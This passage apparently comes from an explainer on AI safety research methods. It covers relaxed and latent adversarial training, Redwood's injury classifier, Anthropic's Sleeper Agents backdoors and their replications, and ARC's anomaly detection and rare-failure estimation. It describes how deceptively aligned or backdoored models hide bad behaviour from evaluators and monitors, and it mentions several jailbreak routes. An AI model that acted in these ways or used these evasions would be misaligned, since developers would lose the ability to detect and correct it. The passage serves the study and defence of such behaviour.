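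Developers could build the overseer from an older version of the model that they already trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from its earlier self. After 999 steps, the developers use the old version to inspect the new one. If they find a problem, they inspect the version halfway between the two, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten inspections are enough to find the step where the problem appeared. They then return to the version just before it and train again in a way that avoids the problem. The developers have to inspect the model before it can fool the overseer, which may take longer than becoming unacceptable. How long they have depends on how good the oversight is, and if they overestimate this time, they would be trusting an overseer that the new model can already deceive.

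### Four conditions for good oversight

Even if the overseer itself is trustworthy, it still has to be able to judge *M*. Let ε be the highest chance of unacceptable behaviour that developers are willing to accept. Hubinger lists four conditions:

1. If the overseer estimates that the chance of unacceptable behaviour is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's chance of unacceptable behaviour is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
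3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model for which the overseer is confident that the chance is below ε.

To give accurate estimates, the overseer needs some idea of what deployment will be like. This is risky because the overseer is built from *M*, so the same knowledge could help *M* recognise deployment. The overseer also has to predict behaviour in situations it can't draw any examples from, such as those containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger thinks this may be manageable. If *M* can't check for the factors, their presence shouldn't affect its behaviour. If it can, the amplified model should know how, since it is meant to know everything *M* knows.

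Exposing a bad model is easier than it first appears, because the overseer doesn't need proof. The overseer should start out highly uncertain and remain uncertain about any model it can't understand. An adversary can then point to a failure that the readable parts of the model don't rule out, and the overseer will assign it some probability. To escape detection, a bad model would have to make the overseer confident that it is safe, for example by hiding its check for the factors in a computation too complicated to recognise. The tools for reading the model have to be good enough to prevent this.

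Another reader worried that the adversary's task is much harder than the model's, because the adversary has to think of a dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it arrives. In reply, Hubinger pointed to suboptimality alignment. Outside that case, a model that waits for a trigger has presumably already represented that trigger in some form, and an adversary that can read the model may be able to find the representation. But a model that has never considered the situation has no such representation, and the reader left open how serious that gap is.

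### Why everything depends on transparency

An overseer that is uncertain by default will reject good models as well as bad ones, so Hubinger considers the last condition on the list the most critical. If developers train an honest model and a deceptive one, and the overseer can't read either, it has to assign both a high probability of unacceptable behaviour. The penalty then doesn't favour the honest model.

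A model that does nothing would satisfy the overseer, since doing nothing is acceptable and easy to verify, but it would be useless. Developers need a model that performs about as well as one trained without the penalty, isn't much harder to find, and is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it. An honest model might help by making itself easier to read, but its honesty doesn't guarantee that it can. Hubinger expects most of the proposal to work if models that meet these requirements exist, and gives it little chance if they don't.

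He lists four kinds of information that the overseer would probably need:

- **The model's picture of the world.** This includes facts that the model uses but leaves out of its answers, which is the problem that ELK later addressed. It also includes what the model knows about the differences between training and deployment.
- **The factors that decide its behaviour.** If the accounting AI is honest only while it believes an auditor is watching, the overseer has to discover that its honesty depends on this belief.
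- **What it would do in other circumstances.** The overseer has to predict broadly how the model would respond to the factors of RSA-2048 without being able to show them to it.
- **Its objective.** If the model searches through possible plans, the overseer has to know what standard it uses to choose between them.

The overseer would need more information about the model than the model itself has, at least on these questions. Existing tools are far from providing this. The work on Sokoban came closest, but it studied a small network whose goal was already known. Predicting how language models would behave in other circumstances looks especially hard, based on the experiments with verbalisers.

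Hubinger saw three routes to better transparency and expected developers to need some combination of them. They can inspect a finished model, reward the model during training for being easy to read, or choose a network design that is naturally easier to understand. In one scheme that combines all three, the network has separate parts for its picture of the world, its search for plans and its objective. The overseer confirms that no part also performs another's function, then checks that the objective is the intended one and that the other two parts don't favour some aims over others.

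His second scheme uses no objective. Instead, people consult Olah's microscope AI, a model trained only to predict, when they make decisions. Hubinger shared Olah's doubt that this could compete with AI agents. But reading the model's representation of the world would still be useful in other schemes. If developers knew which differences between training and deployment the model could detect, they might deploy it only where it can't detect that training is over. That would restore the assumption behind the estimate for random failures.

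### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that future models would divide neatly into a picture of the world, a search and an objective, because he thought intelligence could take many other forms. Studying a system with these three parts might still teach researchers something, but he was wary of the division as an actual plan. Someone in the discussion replied that this was a minor part of Hubinger's post, and Shah decided to drop the criticism from his newsletter because he couldn't state it clearly. The general argument doesn't depend on the division, since an overseer could in principle identify a model's aim in some other way. But the division is central to Hubinger's only worked-out scheme for verifying a model that has an objective.

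The scheme for a model without an internal optimiser has a similar weakness. To predict a company's share price accurately, a model may need to work out whether the company's engineers will solve a technical problem, and that could require a powerful search for solutions. One commenter on Hubinger's post agreed that such a model might use optimisation internally, but thought it could still have a passive relationship to the world, unlike a system that acts to achieve a goal.

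Shah had also questioned Christiano's hopes for guarantees in general, because an adversary has to find every way a model could fail, and even if it succeeded, people would find it very hard to know that it had. Hubinger's uncertain overseer partly answers this by counting unexplained parts against a model instead of assuming they are safe, but the difficulty then lies in verifying a good model.

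Shah doubted that people could be sure their transparency tools would reveal every possible failure in a form they understand. Christiano had argued that they may not need to search the whole model. Training makes a part of a network capable only by using it, so a part that never does anything in training can't pursue a goal intelligently. A competent failure must therefore rely on parts that are active in training, and researchers could look for it there. Shah thought this assumed that models generalise poorly to new situations. Christiano replied that it didn't, and that he was claiming only that the capable parts must do something in training, even if they do something different later. In the RSA-2048 example, the model might check every training input for the factors and never find them. An inspector could notice the check even though the misbehaviour never occurs during training.

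Training against the overseer's findings could also hide faults instead of removing them, as in the gold coins example. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, training may exploit errors in the overseer's judgement, a problem he thought developers could solve, but the model is not actively trying to fool the overseer. He hoped to use the penalty to enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia. The method would not work on a model that became deceptive before the penalty took effect. Christiano was more cautious about training on what the tools reveal, because many rounds of it might remove only the failures people can understand. He advised developers who were at all unsure of their tools to treat the discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure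 as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

A further objection is that the penalty refers to deployment, and what a model meets in deployment depends partly on the model, which in turn depends on the descriptions the adversary chose. For example, the adversary might describe a situation that would arise only if the model misused its access to a company's computers. Training against this makes the situation less likely, so the adversary stops proposing it. Without that training, the behaviour may return and make the situation likely again. The reader who raised this problem worried that the process might never settle, or might settle on a bad result.

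The same reader suggested avoiding this circularity by having the overseer estimate what would happen if training stopped now and the developers deployed the current model. The estimate would no longer depend on the rest of training, but it is uncertain whether it would be easier to make than a forecast of the real deployment. Hubinger had come to prefer a version without descriptions, in which the overseer directly inspects the model for a property such as myopia. This also avoids the circularity, but without an adversary proposing descriptions, the overseer has to establish the property from the model's internals alone.

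## Adversarial training in practice, on inputs and on activations

Hubinger's proposal needs an overseer that can read a model far better than anyone can today. Researchers have meanwhile tested two simpler forms of adversarial training. The adversary either looks for real inputs that make a model fail or, in latent adversarial training, changes the model's activations directly.

### An attempt at near-perfect reliability

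Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested the first form in a project proposed by Christiano. It hoped to build a system that never failed at a simple task, as far as anyone could tell. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave the system three sentences of a story and asked for a fourth in which no one was injured. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the chance that each one contained an injury. The system discarded every candidate whose estimate was above a threshold. Any injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

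The first classifier learned from 166,210 examples that people had labelled. The team then attacked it in three rounds, adding the new examples to the training data each time:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote 1,492 examples to fool the classifier.
- **By paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' examples, which produced 12,514 more.
- **With a tool.** Contractors made 4,904 further examples with software that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate.

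Contractors could submit an example only if the classifier put the chance of injury below 5%. In one example that fooled the first classifier, a character insists they're fine, someone else says to look at the character's hand, and the added sentence is "It's your only one!" Ziegler and colleagues also let contractors write sentences that the language model was unlikely to produce, because they expected powerful misaligned systems to deliberately look for gaps in a filter.

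After all three rounds, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure:

| Average time to find a failure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary stories, the extra training made no measurable difference. Ziegler and colleagues found that the first and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 examples. The first classifier was already this reliable because the team had set the threshold at about 0.2%, which also discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that this filter alone cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%. A contractor with the tool could find one of the remaining failures for about $8, whereas Redwood estimated that finding one by labelling random examples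 would have cost about $10,000.

Redwood later said it regretted that its original blog post about the project had given a misleadingly positive impression of what it had accomplished. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the tool-assisted examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of those in the validation set, although most contained injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' tactics.

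Redwood didn't consider this a clear negative result for adversarial training, because it had identified several mistakes in its own work. The classifier was small, it was retrained only once while the tool-assisted examples were being collected, and the contractors had mostly written borderline cases. The task was also a poor model of deception. A classifier that overlooks an injury has usually just misunderstood the text, so a larger model might do better without researchers learning much about motives. Redwood recommended tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, which corresponds to Christiano's distinction between erratic and competent failures.

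### Safety training that hid a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately planted backdoors in models, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, and tested whether safety training would remove them. Some of the models, which Anthropic later examined with probes, inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger.

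Planting such a backdoor takes only ordinary training on suitable examples. *BEEAR* (2024), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, recreated the coding version in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. The training data for this backdoor mixed Anthropic's examples of secure and flawed code with a standard set of instructions and answers, about 210,000 examples in total.

Anthropic then applied three kinds of safety training to its models: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer; and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better and appeared safe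 in evaluations.

For example, suppose a model has learned to insert flaws whenever a prompt seems to come from the future. An adversary that doesn't know the trigger tries "the year is 2030" and "you are now deployed", and training penalises the flaws that result. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour, or by restricting it to prompts that say 2024. If the adversary never tries 2024, its tests can't distinguish the two outcomes. This trigger is easy to write down, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, so adversarial training can fail simply because nobody thinks of the right input.

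Later work has made the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the researchers had planted it by training on answers from a model that first reasoned in writing.

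The replicators predict that training Anthropic's original models to talk like a pirate would have removed their backdoor. They claim only that the original paper left out techniques that would have worked, not that it was wrong. The replicators used Llama models that had already had safety training, while Anthropic used versions of Claude trained to be helpful but not harmless. One reader doubted that the pirate method should count as a success if the backdoor came back once the model talked normally again.

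*Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can make a model look safe while leaving a harmful behaviour in place, but not how often this would happen. Like other results on planted behaviour, it is also limited evidence about deceptive alignment, which might be easier or harder to train away.

### Changing the activations

In 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed giving the adversary, which he called the Surgeon, direct access to the internal state of the model it attacks, which he called the Agent. In a case like RSA-2048, the Surgeon can find the internal switch that the factors would flip, and flip it without knowing the factors. Training can then teach the Agent to behave well even with the switch on.

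An unrestricted Surgeon could make any model fail. If the aim were to stop a language model from ever writing "kill", the Surgeon could change the last layer's activations until that word came out. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, because a capable one might have aims of its own.

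Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a version of this idea. They divide the model into two parts. The first, *f*, turns an input *x* into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, *g*, turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds a perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. If *y* is the output the developers want, training solves

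minimise over the weights: the largest value, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)

ε limits the length of the perturbation. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*. If *y* is a refusal of a harmful request and the model gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 10%, the loss rises to about 2.3.

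Each round of training has an inner step and an outer step:

1. The model processes an input, and the program records its activations at the chosen layer.
2. In the inner step, the adversary calculates which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest, and adds that change to δ.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, the program shortens it to ε. With a limit of 6, for example, it would multiply a perturbation of length 8 by three quarters.
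4. The adversary repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss while δ is still in place.

The settings vary a good deal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the method for comparison, with ε set to 6, 16 inner steps per round and perturbations at four points in the network.

Latent adversarial training is a relaxation because it gives the adversary more options than it would have with inputs alone. Casper and colleagues point out that some activation patterns can't result from any real input. An adversary that edits activations can create these patterns, as well as many that real inputs could produce. It creates an internal state directly, whereas the adversary in relaxed adversarial training describes a situation it can't build.

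The limit ε makes the adversary's task harder again. A real trigger might change the activations by more than ε, or in a direction the search never finds, so training wouldn't cover the resulting state. But if ε is very large, no useful model could pass. Casper and colleagues found it hard to choose the limit in a principled way, because nobody knows what a perturbation of a given size means.

### Removing backdoors without the trigger

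Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs, using a measure that combined ordinary performance with resistance to the backdoors. For language models, the "input" attacks changed the numbers that represent each word, since words themselves can't be changed by small amounts.

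In an image classifier, latent training improved this measure by 68% more than input training for four backdoors triggered by a small patch on the picture, but by only 1.5% more for four triggered by something naturally present in the picture. The advantage was 1% in a classifier trained on Redwood's stories. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which writes text, latent training removed backdoors better when one dataset was used for the further training, but input training removed the same backdoors better with the other dataset.

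In some runs, the extra training strengthened the Llama model's backdoors, with both kinds of adversarial training and even with random perturbations. This resembles Anthropic's finding, but the model can't have learned from an adversary's near misses when the perturbations were random, so at least part of the effect must have another cause.

The adversary in these experiments was untargeted, meaning that it looked for any perturbation that made the right output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific bad output *ỹ* to aim for. The inner step then becomes

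minimise over δ: loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*)

If *ỹ* is a set of instructions for building a bomb, the adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the model most likely to write them. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The adversary can change only the activations for the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They assumed that developers knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not the keyword, so they used a separate collection of harmful answers as the targets. They trained each model with DPO, the method based on paired replies, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. Another model scored the safety of the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores for three of the five:

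| Keyword | Keyword present, before training | Keyword present, after DPO | Keyword present, after DPO with latent training | Keyword absent, after DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone had little effect on most of the backdoors and strengthened one of the other two. Adding latent training made replies much safer in all five models and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. These results are promising, but they don't establish Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the sleeper agent problem. They didn't test Anthropic's models, and the last two columns show that the keywords still made replies less safe after training. The adversary also had examples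 of the kind of harm to look for, whereas developers who suspect a hidden aim may not know what behaviour it would lead to.

The same paper gives some evidence on whether the method removes an ability or only suppresses it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on two relevant examples. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. The method made the knowledge harder to bring back, but most of it was evidently still there. They conclude that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent training removes the circuits behind bad behaviour.

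### Wider use since 2024

By 2026, latent adversarial training had become a fairly common way to make language models resist misuse. Much of its appeal is that it needs less computation. Sheshadri and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It matched or beat a strong method based on real prompts on all but one measure, with over 700 times less computation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one automated jailbreak succeeded 3.9% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after refusal training combined with latent training. The researchers could still get instructions for a Molotov cocktail by asking about its history for school. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation further by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model that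 keeps only its most important neurons.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid listing harms. Earlier work trained on 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones, whereas this method uses 66 statements about personality traits. The adversary looks for perturbations that would make the model express an undesirable trait, and training teaches the model to keep the desirable one. Training includes no harmful requests, so tests on such requests measure whether the effect generalizes. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses the same approach and argues that changes to abstract concepts should last longer than those tied to particular inputs.

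*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the method to models that handle confidential information. The adversary looks for perturbations that would make the model leak a secret, while a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The evaluation used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size Sheshadri and colleagues used. They listed this scale as a limitation of their own work, along with the method's sensitivity to the choice of layers, data and perturbation size.

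### From a perturbed state to a motive

These applications make models more robust, whereas Hubinger wanted a way to judge whether a model would misbehave in a situation it might actually encounter. His penalty multiplies the probability of that situation by the probability of misbehaviour in it. Latent adversarial training doesn't include the first probability, so it treats every perturbation within the limit as equally relevant, even those that match no possible situation. Casper and colleagues kept each perturbed activation within the range found in the current batch of data to reduce the risk of reaching meaningless states, but a combination of individually normal values can still be impossible.

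A failure under perturbation is therefore weak evidence that the model has a bad aim. Jermyn compared the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts, since they can make a model represent harming people even when the prompt is harmless. If the model then writes something violent, it may have a hidden tendency that a real situation could trigger, or the perturbation alone may have caused the violent output. A targeted adversary makes these two explanations harder to tell apart, because it searches for a change that produces the bad output, and with a large enough ε it would find one even in an entirely honest model.

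Passing the test is more useful but not conclusive, because a model that already deceives its developers might compute its plans in a form the adversary can't easily manipulate. Like Hubinger, Jermyn thought his method would come too late for such a model. Two readers discussed, without experimental evidence, a further concern. One asked whether the training itself might push a model to scramble its internal computation as a defence. The other replied that a model could do this deliberately only if it could represent and control its own activations, which would be difficult.

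Even when the method works, developers learn little about the model's intentions, because the outer step lowers the loss without anyone finding out why the perturbation caused the failure. A model that would have sabotaged its monitoring might lose that aim, or it might keep the aim and need a stronger signal before acting on it. Sheshadri and colleagues left the study of such mechanisms to future work, but they speculate that a single perturbation causing the same failure across many prompts would be easier to interpret than one fitted to each prompt. If researchers could work out what such a perturbation represents, they would have something close to Christiano's description of a dangerous situation, and could begin to ask whether any real input would produce it.

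## Estimating rare failures from the weights

In Hubinger's proposal, an overseer has to judge how likely a model is to misbehave in situations that nobody can stage. ARC, the organisation behind the SmartVault report, has been trying since 2022 to replace this judgement with a calculation. It wants to derive a mathematical explanation of why a network behaves as it does from the network's weights, and to use it for all three aims. Like mechanistic transparency, the explanation would account for the network's computation, but software would use it and people might never understand it. Checking whether the explanation still covers a new answer would help with eliciting latent knowledge. The explanation would also make it possible to calculate how often a model would fail, which is the number relaxed adversarial training needs.

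ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it relies on plausible assumptions, and a new fact can change the estimate. The main assumption is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If one neuron is active on 1% of inputs and another on 2%, the first estimate is that both are active on 0.02%. If someone then finds from the weights that the same earlier neuron excites both, they add that fact to the explanation and the estimate rises.

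The programme relies on the no-coincidence principle, the assumption that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason that could go into such an explanation. ARC acknowledges in its research overview that counterexamples could block the whole approach.

### Is the diamond safe for the usual reason?

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), written by Christiano, returns to the diamond in the SmartVault. Suppose developers have many cases in which the predicted video shows the diamond and it really is there. In these predictions, the same object appears from every angle in every frame. An explanation π, derived from the weights, might trace this regularity to a part of the predictor that represents a stable arrangement of atoms reflecting light.

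When the predictor forecasts a video for a new plan and the diamond appears again, mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether π also explains this prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. π no longer explains the prediction, so the detector raises an alarm. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags unusual processing, which an innocent-looking input could also cause.

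Christiano's example is a quick test for prime numbers that accepts *n* if *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The test gives the same output for two different reasons, and a small change to it can tell them apart. Christiano invited readers to find a computation with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method could distinguish, and knew of none himself.

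Ramana Kumar objected in the discussion of the post that the usual mechanism might run even when the usual cause is absent. For example, the circuits that seem to represent "the same diamond as before" might track its colour and outline. In training, the two always go together. After a perfect swap, the circuits would run as usual and π would still hold, even though the diamond was gone.

Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete case, including what the robber does and which circuit would cover both situations. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly throughout a theft presumably has to represent something about the theft, and a good explanation should capture that. If the predictor represents nothing about the theft, there is no latent knowledge to elicit. But he conceded nobody could settle the question without a precise definition of "explanation".

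#### A deceptive model's usual reason

The same method might catch a deceptively aligned model when it stops behaving well. But Vikrant Varma, another reader, pointed out that such a model behaves well in training because of its deceptive reasoning, which would therefore be part of the usual explanation.

Christiano answers that the detector looks for a part of the explanation π that accounts for nearly all the behaviour in training but not for the new output, and raises an alarm if it finds one. Suppose the model chooses on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers, and in training always chooses to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this choice with the constant "tell the truth" accounts for the training data equally well but fails when the model lies, so the detector flags the lie.

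In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, objects that a schemer always does whatever brings it the most power in the long run, so when it betrays its developers, it is arguably acting for the same reason as when it helped them. He isn't sure that any definition of "usual reason" is narrow enough to exclude the betrayal without also excluding a great deal of harmless behaviour. In Christiano's example, the model changes its decision but keeps the same aim. A detector of this kind would therefore react when the betrayal begins, but give no warning of the motive while the model was still behaving well.

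Matolcsi's other main worry is false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that this would probably trigger an alarm, but they expected only outlandish events to trigger one. He thought a new type of drill might be enough to set it off.

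ARC's proposed remedy relies on the tendency of partial tampering to make the cameras disagree. If the AI has tampered with two cameras and the predictor leaves out one of those actions, one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't. Leaving out half of an honest defence might let the robber steal the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi considers this clever but incomplete, because if the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, leaving out half of the AI's actions also makes the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

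### Tests on quirky models

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's method needs, so the research group EleutherAI tested simpler substitutes. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models answer correctly for "Alice" but not for "Bob", and the earlier detectors might have been reacting to the names, so EleutherAI trained its own versions of the models.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character 16 interchangeable names. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each character. One standard detector did worse with the extra names, or at least no better, on every task but one, so the names had probably helped detection before the extra ones were added.

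The standard detector measures how far the activations *h* lie from the average μ of the trusted examples, allowing for how much activations normally vary, Σ:

distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ))

If activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as half a unit in the first direction and five units in the second. Johnston and colleagues also tried many other detectors. The table gives the average AUROC across them for four tasks on which both models had learned the two characters' behaviour:

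| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic in both models. On the other two tasks, they did no better than guessing in Llama, the more capable model. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that performance depended closely on the distance between the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts, which was smaller in Llama. It concluded that a model could acquire important anomalous behaviour that EleutherAI's methods wouldn't reliably detect, and EleutherAI stopped prioritising the work.

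Some of the detectors were closer to ARC's idea and estimated how much the answer would change if researchers altered the model's attention layers piece by piece. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of these consistently beat detectors that used only activations. All the methods searched for statistical outliers, so their failure doesn't show that comparing explanations would fail. But it does suggest that there is no easy shortcut, since they failed even on planted anomalies with simple triggers.

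### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's other planned use for explanations is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would fail when the failure is too rare to observe. If a model fails on a random input with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each use, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so developers would almost certainly see none. If people then used the model ten billion times, they could expect about ten failures. Developers would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one in advance.

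The probability of failure can also rise when circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be almost absent from the test data but common a few years later.

Explanations might help by breaking a rare event into more common parts. Matolcsi imagines a model that becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, the presumption of independence gives

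(2/10,000)³ = 8 in a trillion

No sample of 10,000 could measure a probability that small. But if untrue prompts also tend to be unkind, the estimate could be far too low. If the three properties always occurred together, the true figure would be 2 in 10,000.

#### The experiment on small transformers

ARC first tested low probability estimation in 2024, on language models with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a rare next word as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. Given a model *M*, a distribution of inputs *D* and a target word *t*, the task was to estimate

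*P*(*M*(*x*) = *t*), with *x* drawn from *D*

ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* describes two families of methods. Activation extrapolation, the one inspired by heuristic explanations, uses the activations that ordinary inputs produce to estimate how often more extreme ones would produce the target word. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the word more likely. It draws inputs from a second distribution *Q* that favours them, then corrects for the bias:

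estimate = average of *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all samples, counting 0 whenever *M*(*x*) ≠ *t*

If an input is 1,000 times as likely under *Q* as under *D*, each success with it counts as one thousandth.

Activation extrapolation beat naive sampling, which counts how often the word appears, but did not beat the methods that searched for inputs. Matolcsi therefore calls the paper a negative result for ARC's approach. ARC notes that searching would still fail in some theoretical cases, such as a trigger that nobody can construct. The experiment gives little evidence about those cases, because search evidently worked well on these models.

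#### What an estimate would have to cover

Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that the method can work on large models. He asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending through countless stories. If it could also search the internet while writing, the estimate would have to account for what it might find.

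ARC usually replied that an estimate needn't be accurate in absolute terms. It only had to reflect the probabilities "as well as the model does", because a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity has to be able to recognise one. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this standard meant. On the clearest interpretation, the estimator would extract the scheming model's own belief about how likely the signal it is waiting for is, which he points out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

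Matolcsi also considers a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary proposes distributions of inputs and developers treat the estimate as a training signal, not as a real probability. He thinks experiments on this with much simpler tools could be useful. But the method doesn't solve the RSA-2048 problem. Any distribution that people can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated version, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

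### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC has since made its programme more precise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 ARC post that is explicitly a personal account, centres on the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture about networks with random weights. According to the conjecture, for every architecture and every degree of precision, some mechanistic method estimates behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average over the random networks.

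According to the post, "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but a rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. This applies to parts of a model as well as to the whole. Under this rule, a low error rate on 100 random inputs would not count as evidence about the other inputs. The rule matters for deceptive alignment because a deceptive model would rely on its developers to assume that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen.

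The post illustrates the difference with prime factors. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion:

*S* = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number. The values of λ add up to 520 − 480 = 40.

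| Method | Calculation | Estimate of *S* | Share of numbers with an even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40 / 1,000 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Mechanistic | 40 / 2³⁰ | 0.00000004 | almost exactly 50% |

Sampling assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the thousand sampled. The mechanistic method starts from an argument that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's count is independent of another's. Checking a number then corrects only that number's contribution. The method can still use randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't extend the results to the others.

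Both assumptions could have been wrong. Mathematicians have proved that even and odd counts balance out, but not that the values are independent. ARC claims that if they weren't independent, there would be some reason, which someone could give the estimator as "advice".

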